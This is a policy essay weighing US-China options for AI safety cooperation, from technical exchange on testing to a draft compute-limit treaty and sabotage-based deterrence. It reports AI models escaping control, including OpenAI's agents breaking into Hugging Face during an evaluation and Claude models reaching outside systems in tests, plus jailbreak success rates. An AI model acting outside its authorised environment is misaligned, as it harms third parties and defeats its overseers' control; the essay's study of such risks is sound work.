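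Beijing also restricted the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it. China therefore seems determined to replace American chips even if the United States loosens its export controls, and tighter controls may speed up the effort. American chips will become less useful for bargaining as Chinese factories improve, so Washington cannot assume that it will still have this leverage after years of pressure.

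China can also apply pressure, which may let it refuse American demands even though it is behind in AI. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and mines 36 percent of its antimony, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). According to the same report, Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

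The best evidence for McGuire's approach is how the talks restarted. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before the Beijing summit, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos led officials on both sides to discuss an emergency channel. An American breakthrough therefore helped bring China to the talks. But Mythos alarmed American officials too, so the episode may show that a dangerous model makes governments want to talk, whoever built it. It also led to a dialogue rather than limits on AI development. Four years of chip controls have not persuaded China to accept such limits either, though McGuire could fairly say that the controls have had too many loopholes to test his idea.

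### Why a secure leader would accept limits

Even if pressure persuaded China to agree, the United States would still have to want the agreement. The model in the previous section suggests why it might not. In its starting case, signing was better than not signing if the chance of undetected cheating was below one third.

A longer US lead would make Chinese cheating less harmful, because China would have further to catch up, but it would also make an open race more attractive to the United States. Suppose S, the value of complying while China cheats, rises from −3 to 0, and P, the value of an open race, rises from 1 to 2. If R, the value of mutual restraint, stays at 3, the limit of (R − P) / (R − S) is (3 − 2) / (3 − 0), which is still one third. If P rises to 3, the United States has no reason to sign even if it can detect every violation. Pressure that makes China more willing to accept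 limits can therefore make the United States less willing to accept them.

A country far ahead would still have some reasons to sign. Its own models could escape control, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and a Chinese open-weight model that helps terrorists would be just as dangerous if it arrived two years later. The leader might also accept rules that its companies already follow. These are good reasons for Washington to promise testing or incident reporting, but much weaker reasons to slow down its own development. China shares the interest in testing and reporting, and might agree to both without years of pressure.

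Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk of AI, above safety and job losses. An official who believed that would probably use a two-year lead to pursue a three-year one. McGuire himself expects China to have little leverage in the negotiations he hopes for. China would then have no good way to make the United States keep its side of the agreement, and would have a strong reason to go on building its own chips after signing.

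## The case for technical exchange without negotiation

Some analysts would avoid these problems by asking neither government for concessions. Experts from the two countries would share knowledge about how to test AI models and keep them under control, and each government would decide how to use it. MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep chips out of the talks, also think the talks should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. Sheehan (2026), who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would keep building more powerful AI while making it safer, because its own security requires both, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus.

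### Safeguards that need no enforcement

If a government would have done something anyway, it will keep a promise to do it without anyone checking. Suppose that testing a new Chinese model for help with bioweapons, and training it to refuse, costs China 3 units in money and delay but spares it 5 units of expected harm. China gains 2 units even if the United States does nothing. Technical exchange can help when a safeguard costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. If Chinese laboratories had to invent the tests themselves, bringing the total cost to 6, they might not bother, but American advice that lowered the total to 4 would make testing worthwhile.

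Now suppose that users can easily remove the model's refusals, so the only real safeguard is to withhold the model. That costs China 8 and still spares it only 5, so China would lose by acting alone. If withholding the model also spared the United States 5, and the United States withheld a similar model on the same terms, each country would gain 10 at a cost of 8. Both would benefit from that deal, but each would do even better if only the other kept it. They would need verification and penalties, which parallel action does not provide. (The numbers are invented.)

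MacCarthy and Schonander propose starting with a short list of risks: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. Most of these suit parallel action, because a terrorist could use either country's model against either country, and a model that writes faulty code for a power grid hurts its own users first. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, similarly suggests that the dialogue sort shared risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Hacking is harder because both governments want to stop criminals, but their own intelligence services also break into foreign networks. Limits on military AI or on the pace of development would be poorly suited to parallel action, since a state that held back alone could give its rival an advantage.

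MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons as a possible model. They argue that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But that promise was easy to make because it required little change from either country.

### What the experts would discuss

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the AI researchers Knight and Singer (2026) want the two countries to agree on a few severe dangers that threaten both, then compare ways to test for them and guard against them. Experts could discuss red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, including when an AI model can replace human testers or how to test a model that browses the web by itself. MacCarthy and Schonander would add methods for keeping models inside a closed environment, which American companies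 repeatedly failed to do in 2026. Knight and Singer would limit the discussion of safeguards to tools outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, because these reveal little about how a company built the model.

The United States could also learn from China. Sheehan points out that Chinese regulators have run a compulsory registration and testing system for four years without dramatically slowing innovation. An American official drafting a testing law could ask them how long a review takes and which models need one, without copying China's censorship.

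The experts could also define an AI incident, which the planned incident channel still needs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a common definition would make the two countries' records easier to compare. The experts would also have to settle how serious an incident must be before anyone reports it, and who should receive which details. They could test a draft definition on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A definition that required deaths or physical damage would exclude the break-in, while one that covered any AI system acting outside its authorised environment would include it along with many trivial errors.

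Technical exchange doesn't work if only diplomats attend, as the mismatched delegations in Geneva showed. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to bring technical experts from their agencies. But much of the expertise is in companies and universities, as ChinaTalk notes. Knight and Singer would therefore involve people from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also saw the association as a way to work with China on AI safety and learn about its approach.

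In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recommends that the US government consult frontier developers, partly because they can tell which details would give away secrets. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. A company whose model does well on one kind of test has a reason to recommend that test to others.

### An exchange on bioweapon testing

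Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to know whether a new model would help an untrained person make a pathogen. Written questions can't settle this, because someone may have the right instructions and still fail to carry them out in the lab. Knight and Singer describe a more realistic test, called a wet-lab proxy study, in which people with different levels of expertise perform a harmless experiment that stands in for a dangerous one. They work in a secure laboratory, and researchers measure whether those with AI help are faster or more accurate than they would be with published literature alone.

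The laboratory recruits 40 students and gives half of them the model. Two of the 20 students without it succeed, compared with five of the 20 with it. The model seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but in groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference. An American scientist could advise the laboratory to use groups of 200, where the same success rates would mean 20 successes against 50, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to produce. That advice would make the Chinese test much better without sharing any biology or anything about an American model.

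Knight and Singer would share how to run a test but not its sensitive content. Applied to this study, their rule gives roughly the following division:

| Part of the study | Share | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many to recruit and how to divide them | Nothing, apart from personal details |
| Laboratory task | How to run it safely, and general rules for choosing a harmless substitute | The dangerous steps that the task stands for |
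| Use of the model | That some participants should be skilled at using AI | The prompts and other methods that bring out its full ability |
| Scoring | How to record time and errors | The biological knowledge that would make a model dangerous |
| Result | Whether the laboratory completed the study | Detailed answers and scores |
| Safeguards | General designs for filters and usage limits | The model's inner workings |

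The methods for bringing out a model's full ability are the hardest to handle. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Such instructions are valuable to testers, but developers have since built this one into some of their products, so a method for measuring what a model can do may also make it more capable. But if the Americans withhold these methods and the Chinese laboratory lacks good ones of its own, it may get weak answers from its model and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

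Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. But nobody can calculate those percentages in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give better ones, is a safety technique that also improves performance, and it helped turn language models into useful chatbots. An official applying Sheehan's rule a few years ago might have shared it as a safety measure without foreseeing how much it would improve performance.

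If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan would shift the conversation to broader approaches to testing. That would reduce leaks but would probably also make the advice less useful.

### Which subjects are safest to share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

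To find similar opportunities in AI, Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways cooperation could go wrong. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid. It could also give a rival the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

One of the two subjects they judged easiest was writing shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents or securing model weights. Experts would mostly be writing down what both sides already know, so they would have little to leak, though either country could try to bend the standards in its favour.

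The other was research on verification, such as how to prove how much compute a company used to train a model. A better way to measure compute does not make the model more capable. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and one side could build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

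They thought shared infrastructure would be harder, because a computing cluster built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. They said the same of evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do. Knight and Singer treat testing as a priority, even though Singer is one of the paper's 22 authors. The two positions are compatible, since the paper does not advise against working together on evaluations and points to safer topics within them, such as how to tell whether a model scored well only because the test questions were in its training data. But a government that wanted to start with the least risk would start with protocols and verification.

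The paper covers the risks of cooperating on each subject but does not compare the benefits. Its ratings are based on reasoning and examples rather than a record of what leaked from real exchanges. Verification research would be most useful if the two countries eventually signed an agreement that needed verifying, so people who want no agreement may find that exchanges on this subject, their safest option, help make one possible.

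### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Scientists from the two countries already meet without their governments. Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen discussions since 2023, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose founders include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, are among the most prominent. The series has held five meetings, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

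Each meeting ended with a joint statement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for more research on verification. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes their suggestion that countries could require compliance with global standards for access to their markets. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people and escape control.

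These statements are evidence that Chinese and Western experts can describe the dangers in the same words. There is much less evidence that the statements have changed policy. IDAIS reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but that is the organisers' own account, and neither government is known to have adopted the proposed bans. The contacts between experts may prove more useful. The signatories of the Shanghai statement included researchers from Anthropic, the Shanghai AI Lab and a think tank under China's industry ministry, and people like these could staff an official exchange.

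The scientists have also asked for much more than exchange. At the London meeting in April 2026, they called for governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. This was to be done "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They did not say whether the compact should be a treaty.

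It may also be harder to keep bargaining out of official talks. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advised organisers of unofficial meetings to keep them non-partisan and limit negotiation, but acknowledged that meetings between governments might inevitably involve more negotiation.

### Objections from both directions

According to ChinaTalk, some American policymakers see China itself as the main AI safety risk. They have reason to worry that a safer Chinese model would also be a better product. Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which a DeepSeek model gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time when testers used common methods to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. American companies competing with DeepSeek for foreign customers would like to keep that advantage. But the same weakness makes DeepSeek's model useful to criminals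 anywhere, including those who attack Americans, so helping to fix it seems worth some lost sales.

In an exchange, American advice could help fix this weakness if DeepSeek's engineers do not know how to build better safeguards, but it won't if they know how and would rather spend their time and chips on something else. Much research on the problem is already public, which suggests that priorities are at least part of the explanation.

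Knight and Singer can cite gene editing as a case where China tightened its rules without a treaty requiring it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought its rules closer to international standards. But the worldwide scandal over his announcement may have mattered more than any foreign advice. For AI, outsiders could at least check whether an exchange is working, because the 94 percent figure should then fall when CAISI tests later DeepSeek models.

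Critics could also object that regular meetings make Beijing look like a responsible AI power whatever its companies do. Sheehan answers that the Americans can judge whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it, without taking its word. A Chinese official who has run a wet-lab study can explain how he chose the number of participants, while one who has only memorised talking points probably can't. Sheehan concedes that the exchanges would not guarantee action, but he thinks having none would be worse, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume it has none and race harder. If Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety for chips, he would have the Americans walk away.

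People who want binding limits complain instead that exchange is too slow. The London signatories expected that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some of the hacking capabilities of states. A dialogue held every six months would meet twice in that time. In September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from both open-weight and closed models, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. No technical session is known to have followed. Meetings can also give politicians something to show the public instead of a testing law.

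Supporters can reply that an exchange would not delay a treaty, because none is on offer. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries have kept up talks on shared risks when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides found the talks useful. They want the contacts in place before a crisis. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the dialogue might take up red lines and limits on releasing models once the two sides have built some trust.

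Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough. It would fail first where a country loses more than it gains by adopting a safeguard alone. In the earlier example, perfect tests would let China know exactly how dangerous its model was, but China would still lose 8 and save 5 by withholding it, unless the tests showed that it had underestimated the danger to itself.

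## The case for binding limits

Advocates of binding limits think many of the most important safeguards would put a country at a disadvantage if it adopted them alone. If advanced AI could escape its developers' control or help a small group build a weapon, mistakes in either the US or China could endanger people in both.

### Why neither country would stop alone

Suppose, for illustration, that each country's AI programme has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits both countries. If both carry on, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If the United States stops alone, the chance falls to 10 percent and China takes the lead. If both stop, it falls to zero. A president might refuse to give up the American lead for a 9-point reduction but accept a joint halt that removed all 19 points. Xi faces much the same choice, so without an agreement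 both countries may carry on even though each would prefer that both stopped.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies, whose employees had just acknowledged that no single laboratory could risk slowing down.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, close to the eight-month gap CAISI later measured. If both countries paused and nobody else did, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

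Yoshua Bengio rejects the idea that companies have no choice but to race, telling the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "the race is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had slowed down before and would do so again, Roytburg reported. OpenAI's pauses that summer partly support both men, but they totaled 25 days. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead.

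Companies could agree on a longer pause among themselves. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". But rivals who agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was presumably referring to this when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

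The size of the danger is much less certain. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). These incidents are good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but much weaker evidence for what Scher and colleagues fear, a model capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. But nobody has a track record of predicting events like this.

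### How much to limit

Supporters of binding limits disagree about what the limits should cover. Some want narrow bans on particular uses of AI, or on releasing models that fail a safety test. At the Security Council, for example, Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Eleven days earlier, Amodei (2026) had gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the models themselves to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He did not want training to stop. The Indian Express quoted him as saying he believed an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

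Others want development to stop. In 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people endorsed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Under the letter's proposal, the ban would be lifted only once there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty to implement such a ban, which they think might have to last for decades. A treaty has some support on the American right too. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure a strong agreement when Xi came to Washington.

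The choice between these positions depends partly on when a model becomes dangerous. If the main worry is that a terrorist will use a finished model, testing it before release is early enough. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the break-in. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they would limit the training.

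The other disagreement is about how much harm waiting would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a halt lasting decades would lead to a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up benefits but think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far too high. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand would probably side with Amodei, or want no slowdown at all.

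### Baselines and certificates

*America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the *Foreign Affairs* essay by Knight and Singer, makes the mildest proposal for common rules. It calls for "common safety baselines" and compares them to the aviation safety standards that Boeing and Airbus share while competing. However, a regulator must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. Knight and Singer propose no such certification for AI, and a country that ignored their baselines would break no binding obligation.

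MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes mandatory safety tests for AI models. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of hacking, bioweapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test each model against them before its release. The United States would enforce the rule on foreign open-weight models through the companies that distribute them, so Hugging Face or a cloud provider could not host a Chinese model until it had passed.

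Washington could do all this through ordinary legislation. MacCarthy hopes that China would then adopt a similar system or rely on the American certificates, but he expected no agreement from the first round of talks. He argues that Beijing has a commercial reason to take part, because both governments are moving towards banning each other's models for security reasons and certificates would give them grounds to keep their markets open. Chinese developers have a lot to lose, since their open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models.

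The scheme is weak where models are hosted outside American control. A terrorist could still download an uncertified model from a Chinese website, so it would reduce that danger only if Beijing imposed the same rule on Chinese hosts.

Amodei proposed a similar system for individual governments in June 2026. His plan, as Ryan (2026) describes it in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, would require outside tests of models above a compute threshold and let the state block or reverse a dangerous release. Washington has already used export controls to similar effect. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with the controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. An American president could therefore probably keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model, at least for a short time.

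### The Security Council and the employees' letter

At the Security Council, Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as the bioweapons ban. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system for AI incidents. He also asked for common standards for testing models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

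A drawback of this order is that the first promises would take effect before anyone could check them. The bioweapons ban could probably hold without verification, since states have their own reasons to keep it. But it would add to existing law mainly if it led governments to impose duties on AI companies.

The American answer was discouraging for supporters of binding limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international bodies should share best practices, not establish "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Neither addressed the bioweapons ban in the remarks the newspaper quoted.

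In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they said the world lacks. Their reason, quoted in Reece (2026), was that society "may need the option to buy time". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the letter does not call for a pause. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems want a way to slow their development, but it proposes no limit that a treaty could contain.

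### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote out their treaty article by article. It sorts training runs by the amount of compute they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
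| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

This ban would apply to training runs a hundred times smaller than the smallest covered by American state laws on frontier models, which start at 10²⁶ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, because many are already open-weight.

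Each country would also have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into declared sites open to inspection. The rule would cover any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small undeclared group could do little forbidden training.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto the technical staff. The draft also presumes approval for chip sales between members as long as inspectors can track the chips. China could buy chips that Washington now refuses to sell, though sales of chipmaking equipment would still need both governments' consent. That is a much better offer to Beijing than a limit on training with the export controls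 still in place.

The plan is a worse offer to Washington because, as the authors concede, it gives up the American lead. Amodei, by contrast, insists that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The authors also admit that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding obligations in stages.

The proposals differ most in who checks compliance and what happens after a breach:

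| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *America and China Can Make AI Safer* | Nothing | None | Each country for itself | No penalty |
| Amodei at the Security Council | AI for bioweapons, as a first step | None reported | Governments check each other | No penalty reported |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | None | To be developed | To be developed |
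| MacCarthy | Release of uncertified models | A pass in tests for three dangers | Authorised auditors | American hosts refuse the model |
| Scher and colleagues | Training and some research | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both countries and a joint technical body | Sanctions, then disruption |

### Enforcement without a world authority

No court can make the United States or China obey a treaty, so the simplest penalty for a breach is for the other side to suspend the agreement and resume unrestricted development. That threat may be enough to protect a promise to test models, but it works badly for a halt to dangerous training. If American leaders signed the halt because they believed a race might kill everyone, restarting the race would endanger Americans too, so Beijing might doubt that they would do it.

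Sanctions avoid that problem. The draft treaty begins with diplomacy and economic penalties and adds visa bans and chip export controls. The United States and China together could put enormous pressure on a third country. Sanctions would be less reliable if the two used them against each other, since China could retaliate with its controls on minerals.

The draft's last resort is to disable the violator's project. Gathering chips in known places makes this easier, which is one reason the draft calls for it. Under another rule, if a country breaks the limits without permission, the others may assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. This would spare the accuser a difficult argument about motives. The treaty provides a way to settle disputes first, but the rule could still turn a company's careless mistake into grounds for an attack.

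Sabotage could also deter a race without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, makes this argument. It calls the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival sabotages the project. The rival might begin by secretly corrupting a training run through a cyberattack, and later attack the power supply or bomb the data centre. Since each state expects this, none tries for dominance. The paper argues that this deterrent largely exists already, because data centres are big, fragile and hard to hide.

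The main criticism is that a state may not know when to act. Suppose Chinese satellites show that an American data centre has doubled its power use. The company may be training a model that would leave China defenceless, or it may just have more customers. Beijing may wait until it is too late, or it may bomb an ordinary business on American soil, and Washington could retaliate with missiles. A nuclear launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous training run. Sabotage may also achieve little if the company keeps a copy of the model elsewhere.

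Supporters of MAIM can answer that states could agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and build data centres far from cities. That would help, but such an agreement would already be much of a treaty. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a balance based on sabotage could escalate into war and calls for Trump and Xi to sign a treaty against developing unsafe AI. I would not expect the threat of open attack between two nuclear powers to be very believable, and covert sabotage seems more likely.

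### Thresholds that go out of date

A limit on compute gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, close to the threshold at which the state laws apply. The limit on chips would weaken too, because in two and a half years one H100 could do the work of 16 today.

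The treaty's technical director could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The limits also cannot keep falling forever. If a single chip became enough for dangerous training, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers, which, according to the paper, may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

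They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. But a researcher with a new idea needs much less equipment than a company training a frontier model, and one discovery can matter a lot. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, argues that arms-control-style deals between hostile states will not be enough. He wants deep scientific and economic contact, which would let each country learn informally what the other is doing. Such contact might help expose banned research, but it could also spread it.

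MacCarthy's certificates would become outdated more slowly because auditors would test what a model can do, however little compute was used to train it. Auditors would still have to update the tests, and they could act only after the developer had trained the model.

### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty between the US and China would not bind other countries. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. That is enough to train a dangerous model eventually, especially if the US and China stop advancing while others learn to use compute more efficiently.

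Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China could deny chips to countries that refused to join and offer AI services and security to those that joined. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would not accept it as an ordinary party to a treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

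This reply is convincing for frontier training, as long as that takes thousands of chips that few companies can make, but much less so for bioweapons, where one modest model with no safeguards could be enough. Other governments may also resent a council on which only Washington and Beijing sit. The draft lets the council add members only if both existing members agree. Roytburg reported that Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

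### Protecting today's leaders

Limits could also protect the companies and countries that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race is dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slower race might help it stay ahead. Roytburg similarly argued that a few rich companies can most easily meet rules that require extensive testing and verification. If certification cost $5 million per model, for example, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up might have to close.

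Governments could deal with much of this by exempting small companies or paying for their tests. The exemption would have to depend on a model's abilities as well as the company's revenue, since a small company can release a dangerous model.

A freeze on training is harder to make fair. Under the draft treaty, OpenAI could keep selling models it had trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while no newcomer could legally train a rival on the same scale. Established companies would be unable to build better models, but they would no longer face most of their competition. The treaty could reduce this advantage by requiring them to license their existing models at a regulated price.

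Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he feared a few companies and countries controlling AI more than he feared powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good reason for any set of rules to give defenders access to capable models.

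Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race would concentrate power far more than a treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Shielding OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors is a minor harm by comparison if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, but if it is decades away or impossible, the treaty would protect today's leaders for a long time with little benefit.

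## What China wants from the talks

Chinese officials also fear that AI rules will protect whoever is already ahead, and they have said so in policy documents since 2023. Xi announced the first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a month before he and Biden agreed to hold AI talks. It declares that all countries, whatever their size or political system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual name for sanctions and export controls. But it also supports testing AI according to its level of risk, keeping it away from terrorists and using it cautiously in the military. The initiative is therefore compatible with many safety rules, as long as nobody uses them to withhold technology from China.

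The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more detailed. It proposes that countries share information about AI risks and develop emergency responses, and that leading AI countries build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". It also encourages "bold experimentation" and the removal of technology barriers. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that studies AI safety, wrote in its *World AI Conference Recap* that the safety proposals were detailed but that it was unclear how they would be implemented.

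### Whether Beijing would slow down

Neither document mentions a pause or a limit on training. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that countries should "seize this rare, historic opportunity". He wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability".

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had made a similar point at Davos in January 2025, when he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver can't accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) highlighted a warning by one of China's top seven officials that winter against unchecked global competition in AI. Ding is one of the seven, but his comparison was an argument for making AI safe so that China could develop it quickly, not for a pause.

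No Chinese official is known to have confirmed Trump's claim that Beijing, like him, wants to leave AI as it is, or to have flatly refused a slowdown. Still, Beijing has clear reasons to refuse one. A joint halt would leave China about eight months behind with no chance to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI. Amodei's slower pace would be no more attractive, since he insists that China must not overtake the United States.

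### The United Nations and the Shanghai organization

Beijing wants the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where the United States has one. Many of these countries would prefer cheap technology, which China can offer, to strict safety rules.

China has also founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that created it in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more joined soon afterwards. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and Roytburg noted that no major Western democracy was among the founders.

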